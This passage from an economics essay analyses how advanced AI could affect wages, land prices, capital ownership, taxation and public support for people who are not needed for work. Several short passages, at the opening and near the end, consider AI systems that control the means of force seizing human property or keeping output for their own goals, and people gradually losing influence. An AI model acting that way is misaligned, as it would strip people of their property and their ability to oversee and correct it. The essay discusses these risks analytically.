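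Most of these cases favour Yudkowsky and Soares over Hanson. A stronger power protects the ice cream seller, and the foreign companies have something to offer. The Cherokees' treaties did not protect them when the government that had signed those treaties wanted their land. Alaska is the best case for Hanson, but Alaskans are fellow citizens whom other Americans care about. People could rely on the law while they controlled the courts and police, or while AI systems wanted to trade with them. After that, people's property would be safe only if AI systems believed that taking it would endanger their own property. American settlers had little reason to believe that about taking Cherokee land.

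## What human work would pay if machines could do all of it

Even where courts protect everyone's property, most people own too little to live on, so they depend on wages. If human owners directed machines that could do every job, an employer with no preference between people and machines would pay a person no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

### The ceiling

The ceiling on hourly pay is the total cost of a machine over its life, including electricity and repairs, divided by the number of hours of human work it replaces. If that comes to $0.50, someone who works full time, 2,000 hours a year, would earn $1,000 at that rate. This is below the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which is $3 a day, or $1,095 a year. A person working the same hours who needs $20 a day for food and shelter would need a ceiling of at least $3.65 an hour.

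Competition would tend to keep the wage from falling far below the ceiling, as well as from rising above it. If machines cost $0.50 an hour and people worked for $0.40, employers could save $0.10 an hour by hiring people instead, and would bid up wages until the saving disappeared.

For work done on a computer, the ceiling on pay could fall quickly. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. At the slowest of those rates, the cost of automating a job would fall from $50 an hour to $0.50 in about two years, and at the fastest it would take eight months. Robots have not become cheaper nearly as fast, and the newest language models, which handle the hardest jobs, cost more than older ones.

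### Why cheap machines need not mean poverty

Machines that lower wages also lower the prices of what they make. Suppose a meal takes 12 minutes of machine work and the use of some land, and people earn exactly what machine work costs.

| Machine work, per hour | Land, per meal | Price of the meal | Working time needed to buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 | 13½ minutes |
| $0.50 | nothing | $0.10 | 12 minutes |
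| $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.60 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| $0.50 | $5.00 | $5.10 | 10 hours 12 minutes |

If land is free, the worker can buy slightly more food on $0.50 an hour than on $20 an hour when land has a price. If land keeps its price while wages fall, the worker has to work five times as long for the same food. If land also becomes ten times as expensive, because machine owners want it too, nobody can earn enough from work to buy three meals a day.

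Economists who have modelled wages under advanced automation reach very different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about which resources are in fixed supply.

### If labour is the scarce input

*Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) has the most hopeful result, that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. Average wages will rise if investment goods, such as machinery, become cheaper relative to the goods people consume, which the data suggest they do.

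Their reasoning starts with what workers receive, which is the value of output minus the cost of materials and payments to the owners of capital. Suppose a town produces goods worth $100 million, spends $20 million on materials and pays $30 million to the owners of its machines. Workers get the other $50 million. A new technique then raises output to $120 million from the same inputs. The machine owners can't keep the extra $20 million, because anyone can build more machines, and competition pushes the return on them down to the interest rate plus the cost of wear. The supply of workers can't be expanded in the same way, so the extra money goes to them and total wages rise to $70 million.

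This holds for the average wage, and some workers may still lose their livelihoods. It also requires competition between firms and a steady interest rate.

In the longer 2017 version, Caselli and Manning say that if robots were identical to people or better, labour would no longer be scarce. Wages would fall to zero, but so would all prices, as in the row of the table where land is free and a meal always takes 12 minutes of work. They call this total abundance, and say their method can't describe how an economy would get there, because it compares economies that have already settled down. They add that some other input might become scarce, such as a rare earth needed to make robots, and its owners, rather than workers, could then take the gains.

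The model gives a good reason to expect higher average wages while machines still need people, but it is much less informative about an economy in which they don't.

### If only computing power is scarce

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, which might include crafts, hospitality and the courts. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it alongside them.

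If all work is bottleneck work, his equation for output in the long run is:

output = *A* × (computing power + computing power needed to replace all the workers)

Here *A* is the output that one unit of computing power produces. Hiring one more person adds as much output as the computing power they save could produce, and competition sets the wage equal to that added output.

Suppose a worker does what ten units of computing power could do, and each unit produces $5 of output an hour. The worker earns $50 an hour. If there are 100 such workers and 1,000 units of computing power, wages make up half of all income. If computing power then grows to a million units, the workers still earn $50 an hour, but the labour share, the part of an economy's income paid to people for their work, falls to about 0.1%. The labour share can therefore approach zero without any fall in wages.

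Better software does not necessarily lower wages in this model either. If every job needed a tenth as much computing power, one unit could replace the worker, but each unit would produce ten times as much, so the wage would still be $50. A worker's wage falls if machines get better at that worker's job faster than at other jobs. Someone able to do several jobs would choose the one that takes a machine the most computing power.

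Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. He reasons that if a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced goods in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them to the zone would increase society's output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its workers efficiently.

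However, the zone would need land, and would have to outbid the owners of machines for it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production depends on scarce inputs besides computing power and skill. He expects the problem to be limited, partly because AI would help to supply more energy and usable land, and he shows that wages and land rents combined would still rise. But the total can rise even if wages fall, as long as rents rise by more, and that could leave tenants worse off.

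The result also describes workers as a whole rather than individual professions. Restrepo expects pay to change gradually when a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If the obstacle is software, a breakthrough can automate the last task in a profession, and pay there drops suddenly because its members have no other task to move to.

### If land is scarce too

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett (2025) puts land into the equation from the start:

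output = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*

*L* is labour, including the work of AI systems, *K* is machines and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* now stands for the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage equals the output one more worker adds, which is *a* × output ÷ *L*.

With invented exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and no change in technology, wages depend on which inputs grow:

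| What grows 1,000-fold | Wage afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labour only | 6% |
| Labour and capital | 50% |
| Labour, capital and land | 100% |

The first row matches Barnett's short-term worry. A company can start new AI workers as fast as it can get the hardware, but doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and a slow series of permits. If AI workers multiplied much faster than the factories and roads that make work productive, wages would crash. Better technology could prevent this, but in the example it would have to raise productivity 16-fold.

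Barnett's long-term worry is land and energy. Investment can eventually provide enough factories and railways, but it can't create more land. For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farming improved, and wages stayed near subsistence. Barnett expects this pattern to return once technology approaches its physical limits. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long in the past, because workers starved and labour became scarce again. AI workers would remove that protection, since their numbers could keep growing at a wage too low to feed a person.

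He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The equation doesn't produce these figures, and with the exponents above, scarce land lowers wages slowly. Increasing labour and capital a thousandfold only halves the wage, and a doubling of technology's productivity would cancel that fall. For land alone to cut wages by 95%, labour and capital would have to grow about ten trillion-fold. But this form of equation assumes that landowners' share of income stays fixed, here at 10%. If machines and labour are poor substitutes for land, that share will rise as land becomes scarcer, and wages will fall much sooner.

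Barnett's argument that progress must end is also stronger than his argument about when. He calculates that productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by 10^129, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to think growth will stop some day, but we can't infer from it whether wages will crash this century.

### When wages might turn

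Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the period in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks.

Labour stays scarce, and a worker earns more than a machine, as long as there are enough machines to do the automated tasks. Let *K* be the number of machines and *L* the number of workers, and suppose each machine can do one worker's share of any automated task. There are enough machines while *K*/*L* is greater than the ratio of automated tasks to tasks that only people can do. With ten machines per worker, this holds until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks. Past that point, some people have to do tasks that machines also do, and every worker earns only what one machine earns.

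Wages can start falling well before the limit. In one of their examples, with ten machines per worker, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% as automation rises from 83% to the limit of 91%.

More investment in machines pushes the limit back, so the outcome depends on a race between saving and automation. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

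| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

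With the paper's starting values, the wage "collapse" is a fall of about 64%, which would take a worker from $60,000 a year to about $21,000. Whether that is enough to live on depends on how the prices of food and rent change, which the simulations leave out because they have only one good.

Korinek and Suh then add an input that nobody can increase, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of output. Even with the slow, endless automation of the first scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Because the input is fixed, each extra machine is less useful, so investors stop building them and automation outpaces the accumulation of machines.

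In another extension, AI also automates research, so technology improves faster and faster, and wages instead soar even after workers have become interchangeable with machines. Korinek and Suh think fixed inputs would eventually slow both production and research, but they have no model that combines the two effects. Wages could therefore rise enormously and later fall, and none of these papers shows how long they would stay high.

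### Tasks that machines can't do

Wages could stay above subsistence for several reasons even if AI became extremely capable. One is that some necessary work might remain beyond machines.

With Korinek and Suh's parameter values and no input in fixed supply, wages grow fastest if machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly. Above 18%, investment can't keep up with automation, and wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings. Nobody has measured the real rate. Tasks that are hard to automate are most likely to remain in physical work, although general AI models are quickly getting better at controlling robot arms.

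Hard tasks raise pay only for the workers who can do them. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while the majority earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

A government could also reserve some tasks for people by law. Korinek and Suh find that limiting automation to the pace that is best for wages would keep wages growing exponentially. At first this would reduce output only a little, but eventually society would give up nearly all of what it could have produced. Voters might well prefer to let machines do the work and share the proceeds.

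### Buyers who prefer people

The ceiling applies only if the buyer would accept a machine. Some buyers want a human priest, judge or musician, and for them a machine's work is a different product.

Even a weak preference for human work could support wages in a very rich economy. Suppose three billion workers share 1% of all spending. In an economy of $100 trillion a year, each gets about $333 a year, far below the poverty line. If the economy grows 100-fold and the share stays at 1%, each gets about $33,300. The money would have to come mainly from people who own machines or receive income from those who do, because workers can't raise their combined income by paying one another.

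Economists disagree about how long customers' preference for human workers would last. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, lists the "relational sector", in which customers value contact with a person, among the first candidates for lasting scarcity. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly. He treats the human touch as something that enough computing power can make up for, which limits pay even for work that machines don't do. Korinek and Suh call jobs reserved for people "nostalgic", and suggest that keeping human judges would become hard to justify if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

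Buyers also must be able to tell whether a person did the work. American adults could identify images from early versions of the AI image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An illustrator who wants to charge extra for human work may soon need to prove it, while a waiter or live musician does not. Personal services are therefore a safer source of income than anything sold through a screen, at least until robots can pass for people. But there is no evidence yet that such services could employ everyone.

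### Scarce computing power

Wages could also stay high if computing power remained scarce. The ceiling on wages depends on the price employers pay for machine time, which in a shortage can be far above the cost of providing it. The hopeful argument from comparative advantage relies on this scarcity.

The supply of AI computing power is growing fast. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before the next generation of chips. In November Epoch AI added that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole. Growth in agent capacity is the better guide to wages, because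 employers use agents rather than raw computing power.

Demand for computing power has also grown quickly. Anthropic's spending on it is rising fourfold a year, and OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. So computing power may not become plentiful soon, even though supply is rising.

Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how long computing power could stay scarce compared with people. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second and that of a human brain at between 10^16 and 10^18, so the computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If their capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, they would match eight billion brains in about 12 to 17 years. That is an extrapolation, and the need to build power stations and chip factories could slow the growth. The scarcity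 could also end sooner, since a machine may need far less computing power to do a job than the brain of the person who does it now.

Korinek and Suh regard a shortage of computing power as temporary, though possibly long, because high returns on chips lead investors to make more until chips earn no more than other equipment. The shortage would therefore protect wages well only during a transition, unless a lack of something that can't be manufactured, such as energy, kept computing power scarce. That lack would also raise the cost of living.

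### Cheap food and housing

People can live on a low wage if necessities are cheap, and AI could make them much cheaper to produce. Machines could build houses and run farms for little more than the cost of materials and land.

The price of land depends on what else its owner could do with it. By the earlier figures for crops and solar panels, land that grows one person's food could instead produce about $2.40 worth of electricity a day. Ignoring the cost of the panels, if farmers had to match what a solar company would pay for the land, someone earning $1,000 a year ($2.74 a day) would have $0.34 a day left after buying food.

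Land is not yet that scarce. Solar panels could cover deserts and rooftops first, and electricity would become cheaper as panels multiplied. The danger comes later, when an expanding machine economy has used the cheap sites and can still make money from farmland. Housing may become expensive sooner, because people want to live in particular places and better machines can't produce more land in the middle of a city.

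Of the four protections, cheap necessities get the least careful treatment in the models. The Epoch AI essay describes land becoming too expensive to grow food on, and Restrepo describes AI creating more usable land, but neither estimates when one effect would overtake the other. That comparison matters more than the dollar wage, since even $0.50 an hour could support a person if rent and food cost almost nothing. People could also have income besides wages, and Barnett himself expects that they could live well on investments or public support.

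### Pay and jobs in 2026

For the first time since 1929, American workers' combined income has fallen below half of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026).

Crosby (2026) reports in *A new low for American workers* that another measure of the labour share, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The decline started two decades before modern chatbots, so AI can't explain all of it. Corporate profits rose 9% in the second quarter of 2026 alone, which is consistent with machines replacing labour, but also with large firms gaining more power to raise prices.

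Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. If the share drops from 64% to 50% while the economy doubles, workers' total income grows by 56%. Restrepo's model leads to a tiny labour share with good wages, and Barnett's to a tiny share with starvation wages, so we can't tell from the share alone which outcome the economy is heading towards.

Employment data give a clearer sign of change, but only for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. An earlier version of the study put the gap for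 young workers at 16%.

Researchers dispute the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined the earlier version and argued that AI is not the most plausible explanation. However, a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, so it could not have caused any fall in the months before.

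Studies like these usually compare jobs by how much of the work AI could affect, not how much it has taken over. Use is widespread but often light. In a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees reported using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that research can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

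More years of the same data would not settle the long-run question either. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise through most of automation and then fall suddenly, so healthy wages today fit both continued growth and a later collapse. Past job creation is no better guide, because, as Korinek points out in a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and it did so while people were the bottleneck in production.

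Pay in an occupation where machines can already do the whole job would be more informative. If it fell towards the price of the machine, that would show the ceiling on wages in practice. Comparing that pay with rents and food prices in the same years would show whether people could live on it.

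## Living standards without wages

Paying each of the world's 8.2 billion people $20,000 a year would cost $164 trillion. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts world output in 2026 at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so the payments would equal 130% of output. The same table gives $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which counts a haircut as worth the same in every country, and the payments would equal 74% of that. The second comparison is better if the aim is to let everyone buy what $20,000 buys in the United States.

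Even then, little would be left over. People and governments consume roughly three-quarters of world output, and the rest goes to replacing or adding machines and buildings. Payments of $20,000 per person would therefore take up nearly all current consumption, including public services such as schools and hospitals.

In an economy a hundred times larger, the bill would fall to 1.3% of output at market rates, or 0.7% at purchasing power parity. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take about 150 years. It would take less than seven years if output doubled every year, as Binder calculates for a fully automated economy. The net cost would also be lower than $164 trillion, because many recipients would pay more in tax than they received.

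A hundredfold rise in output would not bring a hundred times as much of everything. Suppose someone with $20,000 spends $14,000 on things machines can make and $6,000 on rent, food and power, which depend on land and energy. If the machine-made goods become 90% cheaper and the other bills triple, the same purchases cost $19,400. If the other bills rise fivefold, they cost $31,400, and the person is worse off despite the rise in output. The payments could also push up rents, since they would not add homes in city centres. A payment that rose with the cost of necessities would protect people better than a fixed sum.

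### Shares and land

Property income is the simplest substitute for a wage. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation nearly everything will belong to the people who were richest when it happened, and to their heirs, unless governments redistribute it. They draw on the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, though they think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so as rich people accumulated machines, each machine earned less and workers earned more. Machines that can work without people would remove this limit on the concentration of wealth.

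The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans had no shares at all. If an automated economy paid the average American $1 million a year in dividends and these proportions stayed the same, the average person in the poorest half would get $20,000 a year, and those without shares would get nothing.

Many poorer households own part of a house instead. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but a cheap house doesn't help produce chips, robots or power. Its value comes mostly from an ageing building or from being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. That land might eventually become far more valuable if solar panels and robot factories spread. Tenants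 would gain nothing from rising land values and could lose a great deal.

Whole countries could be left out too. Poor countries have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive. If workers no longer matter, a country's income will depend on the capital it already has. Natural resources would help some countries, but resources earn only about 5% of world income. Foreigners also own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

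Even people who start with capital can fall behind if they live on the returns. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and owners as a group reinvest three-quarters of that, so total capital grows by 15% a year. Someone with $100,000 who spends the whole return will still have an income of $20,000 after 20 years, but total capital will be 16 times as large, so their share will have fallen by 94%. To keep their share, they would have to live on $5,000 a year and reinvest the other $15,000. Their smaller share does no harm when they buy a shirt made by robots, but it does when they bid for a flat against people whose incomes have grown 16-fold.

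Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version of the argument in which equally good AI advisers earn everyone the same return, so each person's share of wealth stays the same. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to become more unequal, because the rich save more and can invest in companies that are closed to small savers. Privately held firms had 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and have 19% now. When one of these firms takes customers from publicly traded companies, an ordinary pension fund ends up with a smaller share of the economy, even if it has sold nothing.

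thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One assumption here is that people will go on owning the capital. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay doubts it, because rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital and AI systems would know before people did which kinds were worth buying. The human share might then fall to roughly zero. That is a serious objection if AI systems own property and invest for themselves. If people own the AI, its better information works for them, or at least for those who own the best systems.

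### Public wealth funds

A government could hold shares on behalf of people who have none. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) treats state investment funds as a form of insurance. If AI stalls, the fund earns little, but people still earn wages that the state can tax. If AI replaces most workers, the fund's shares pay more just as tax revenue from wages disappears.

Other proposals include Universal Basic Capital, which would give individuals their own stakes in AI companies, and windfall clauses, in which companies promise to share exceptional profits. There are no trial results by which to judge either proposal. Windfall clauses are voluntary, so they would not bind any company that declined to sign.

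A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $4,100 trillion to cover the whole bill, or about 32 years of present world output at market rates. In the hundredfold economy that is about a third of one year's output, so a fund that bought assets early and grew with the economy could reach that size. It would have to limit its payments while it grew. With the returns in the earlier example, a fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would keep its share of total capital, while the share of one that paid out its full 20% return would fall as fast as the private saver's did.

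A national fund would probably pay only that nation's citizens. A country without a large AI company could buy shares abroad, but the countries that most needed a fund would have the least money to start one. If people held private stakes instead, they could sell them. Anyone who then spent the money could not earn it back from work, and their children would inherit nothing. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to cap how fast people can spend their capital. They would also subsidise small inheritances, perhaps with a payment to every newborn.

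Trammell and Patel also mention a 2025 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few giant companies, or even one. These companies would sell shares to the public, and governments would regulate them like utilities. This would let small investors buy into the most valuable firms, but would still exclude people with no money to invest.

### Taxes and transfers

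Governments in rich countries rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood think these governments should move to taxing consumption as wages shrink. A steady consumption tax takes the same proportion whether people spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving, and people who live on inherited wealth pay it too. Governments could also tax AI services this way, for example by charging for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Korinek and Lockwood would charge only final consumers at this stage, because taxing the tokens, chips or robots that businesses use would discourage investment.

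The tax rate needed would depend on how much of the economy's output people consumed. If they consumed half the output of the hundredfold economy, a 2.6% tax on their spending would raise $164 trillion at market rates. To raise the same amount, the rate would have to be 13% if they consumed a tenth of the output, and 65% if they consumed a fiftieth.

Korinek and Lockwood's second stage resembles the last of these cases, with autonomous AI systems using a growing share of output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4% a year. If $100 of AI capital becomes $120 in a year, the tax takes $4.80 and leaves $115.20. If people are less willing to postpone consumption,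 the best rate rises to about 11%, which takes $13 and leaves $107. The higher rate gives people more at first, but after about 14 years the lower rate raises more each year because it has let the capital grow faster. Both versions assume that a human government can still make AI systems pay.

Trammell and Patel want a steep, worldwide tax on capital, mainly because it would keep ownership itself widely spread. They accept that it would slow growth and that owners would move their capital to avoid it. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and the first raises its tax, they can send all new investment to the second until they have twice as much there as in the first. This takes about a decade at a return of 5% a year, but less than a year at a return of 100%.

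The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the tax would hurt the people it was meant to help. He reasons that savers demand a certain return and will spend their money if they can't get it. Suppose they want 4% after tax. With a 50% tax, a machine has to earn 8% before tax, so nobody builds machines that would earn between 4% and 8%. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A worldwide agreement would stop capital from moving abroad, but it could not make people save.

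Albrecht also doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. For it to reach zero, unless machines could replace people perfectly in every task, new capital would have to keep earning enough to cover its loss in value and the return savers demand, however much capital already existed. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and savers want 3%, capital would have to return 33% a year for ever. This is a good reason to doubt the extreme case, but people whose own wages collapsed would still need another income, even if workers as a whole kept a third of the total.

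His objection to the tax is strongest during the transition. Once wages make up little of anyone's income, slower growth hurts workers less, and poorer people may gain more from redistribution than they lose from slower growth. He notes that governments could tax consumption or land instead. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel had already accepted that, in a simple model, a flat consumption tax would do no economic damage if the revenue were shared equally. They think it would not stop wealth from concentrating, however.

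They consider a tax on land and other natural resources too small to limit inequality, because it can't raise more than the 5% of income that these resources earn. But the revenue could be enough to support everyone. Five per cent of present output is about $770 a person. If the share stayed at 5% in the hundredfold economy, it would be $77,000 a person, nearly four times the $20,000 payment. The main difficulty is separating the value of a farm's land from the value of the irrigation its owner installed.

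Transfers can reach people who own nothing, but a country whose people own few machines and consume little would have too little to tax to fund the payments alone. Supporting all 8.2 billion people would require rich countries to pay for foreigners on a vast scale, which Trammell and Patel consider even more utopian than a global capital tax. A local trial of cash payments could show how recipients spend the money, but not whether taxes would still raise enough once most people had no wages.

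### A claim on computing power

People could also receive computing power itself, to use or rent out. Korinek and Lockwood discuss taxing computing power rather than giving it away, but a government could collect such a tax in computing time and distribute that time to people.

An equal share of the world's computing capacity would be worth very little today. Based on Restrepo's estimate of that capacity, each of the world's 8.2 billion people would get the equivalent of four seconds to six minutes of one brain's work a year.

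A person's share of computing capacity could grow quickly, but this would depend heavily on how the claim was worded. If total capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 119 times as large after five years. A right to particular chips would then cover less than 1% of its original share of capacity, and the chips would be out of date. A right to a fixed percentage of all capacity would keep pace, but somebody would have to pay for the new chips. People without an internet connection would need someone to rent out their share for them. If computing became cheap while food and rent did not, even a fixed percentage might not cover a month's bills.

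### Whether an AI economy needs human customers

Some people think companies will have to make sure the public has money, because they need customers. In *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the economist Alex Imas's warning that if nobody works, nobody buys the products. In the blog essay *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that this lack of buyers would endanger the AI as well.

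The "leash" is the AI's dependence, for at least 10 to 20 years, on a chip industry that people run. According to the essay, AI will replace office workers long before it can replace factory workers or engineers. The unemployed will stop buying phones and computers, frightened companies will cancel investments, and governments will cut research to pay for welfare. A chip factory breaks even at about 70% of capacity and can't survive for long below 50 to 60%, so the industry will lose whole factories instead of shrinking gradually. The AI will then run short of chips.

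The world spent $656 billion on chips in 2024, and dnhkng estimates that the industry needs at least $300 billion a year. In the essay's scenario, a basic income of $15,000 for 250 million American adults after the crash would cost $3.75 trillion, but only 1% of it would reach chipmakers. Total spending on chips in 2035 would be $334 billion, barely above that minimum.

That total contains a mistake. The essay cuts company spending of $350–400 billion by 40%, which leaves at least $210 billion. The sum for 2035 includes only $150 billion, the amount the essay describes as lost. With the correct figure, the total is at least $394 billion, well above the minimum. The 1% is also too low, because it leaves out what happens to the other 99%. If people spend their basic income on food and rent, farmers and builders receive that money, and in an automated economy they would spend much of it on machines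 full of chips.

When a company replaces a worker, the worker's wage becomes somebody else's income, and total spending falls only if the new recipient doesn't spend it. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods. Workers earn $60 and spend it all, while owners earn $40, consume $10 and invest $30. After automation, workers earn $10 and owners earn $90. If the owners consume $15 and invest $75, total spending is still $100, although most of it now goes on data centres, robots and mines. If they invest only $45 and hoard the rest, spending falls to $70 and factories close.

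So far, investment in AI has supported demand. Xinhua's report on an IMF forecast says that economies benefiting from the AI investment boom offset those hurt by war in the Middle East. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a Chinese account of the same forecast, adds the IMF's warning that if investors lost confidence in AI's profits, they could cut spending sharply and set off a fall in share prices. Today's investors mostly expect to sell to people or to businesses that serve people, so the boom doesn't prove that machines can replace customers altogether.

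dnhkng anticipates the reply that rich technology companies would keep the chip industry going by themselves. The essay answers that their suppliers also sell to carmakers and makers of medical devices, and might close if those customers disappeared. A new supplier of chip-grade chemicals can take two or three years to qualify, and a rare-earth processing plant seven to ten years to build. Each technology company would also prefer to let the others pay.

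These are risks in a sudden crash, but a buyer who badly needs a chemical can pay more for it. Suppose a plant has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 10,000 tonnes, so each tonne has to cover $10,000 of those costs. If the plant loses 60% of its sales, each remaining tonne has to cover $25,000. A chipmaker would probably pay that to avoid stopping a factory worth $20 billion or more, but the plant could close before anyone offers the higher price.

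In the longer run, the owners of machines do not need the public as customers. An owner who gives people $100 so that they can buy $100 of his goods has given the goods away. That can make sense in a slump, when factories would otherwise stand idle, and governments often spend for this reason. But once the machines are running at capacity, the owner could use the same output for more machines, a private space programme or anything else he wants. An AI acting for itself could do the same, as in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. Neither would have a commercial reason to keep everyone at $20,000 a year.

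### Affordable and secured

Paying every person on Earth $3 a day, the extreme-poverty line, would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 4% of current world output at purchasing power parity. The world can already afford that, yet hundreds of millions of people live below the line. Growth could make $20,000 each just as affordable, and many people could still go without it.

The payment is affordable only if output grows much faster than the cost of the land, food and energy that people need, and enough of that output goes to consumption instead of more machines. If output doubled every year, it would meet the first condition within a decade unless those costs soared.

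Securing the income is harder. Each person needs a claim to it that does not depend on having a job or having bought shares early enough. The claim has to rise with the cost of living, survive one person's bad decisions and reach people in countries with little to tax. It also has to be enforceable. While people own the AI, courts and tax offices can enforce it, provided that governments stop owners from moving their capital out of reach. If AI systems own the machines and control the means of force, shareholders and tax offices will receive only what those systems choose to pay.

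## Whether people who are not needed would still be provided for

A government that could afford to support everyone would do so only if the people running it had a reason to. One reason today is that healthy, educated people pay taxes. Suppose schooling a child costs the state $100,000 and adds $150,000 to the taxes that child will later pay, a gain of $50,000. If automation cut wages so far that the extra tax fell to $15,000, the state would lose $85,000 on every pupil. The school would then stay open only if voters or officials valued education for its own sake.

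Some writers think most of what states and companies do for ordinary people depends on calculations like this one. If they are right, AI that could replace workers, soldiers and officials would end people's wages and at the same time weaken the reason states and companies have to support those people.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broad version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well only because these systems could not function without people. People would lose the influence this gives them as machines became the better choice for one role after another, even if no AI ever sought power.

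A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. People then earn less and have less influence over what companies produce. The state also needs fewer of them as taxpayers and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". In his view, democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power had stronger armies and economies.

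Duvenaud expects mass unemployment to make governments less tolerant. If 30 or 40% of people had all day to protest, and AI to help them organise, a government might restrict their freedoms to keep functioning. It would also no longer need people to move about freely to get to work. And if everyone lived on payments from a fixed pot, each group's gain would be another's loss, which is not true of wages.

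All this could happen while elections continue. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a spiral in which officials hand more decisions to AI because human debate looks slow. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and although they can still vote, their votes change very little.

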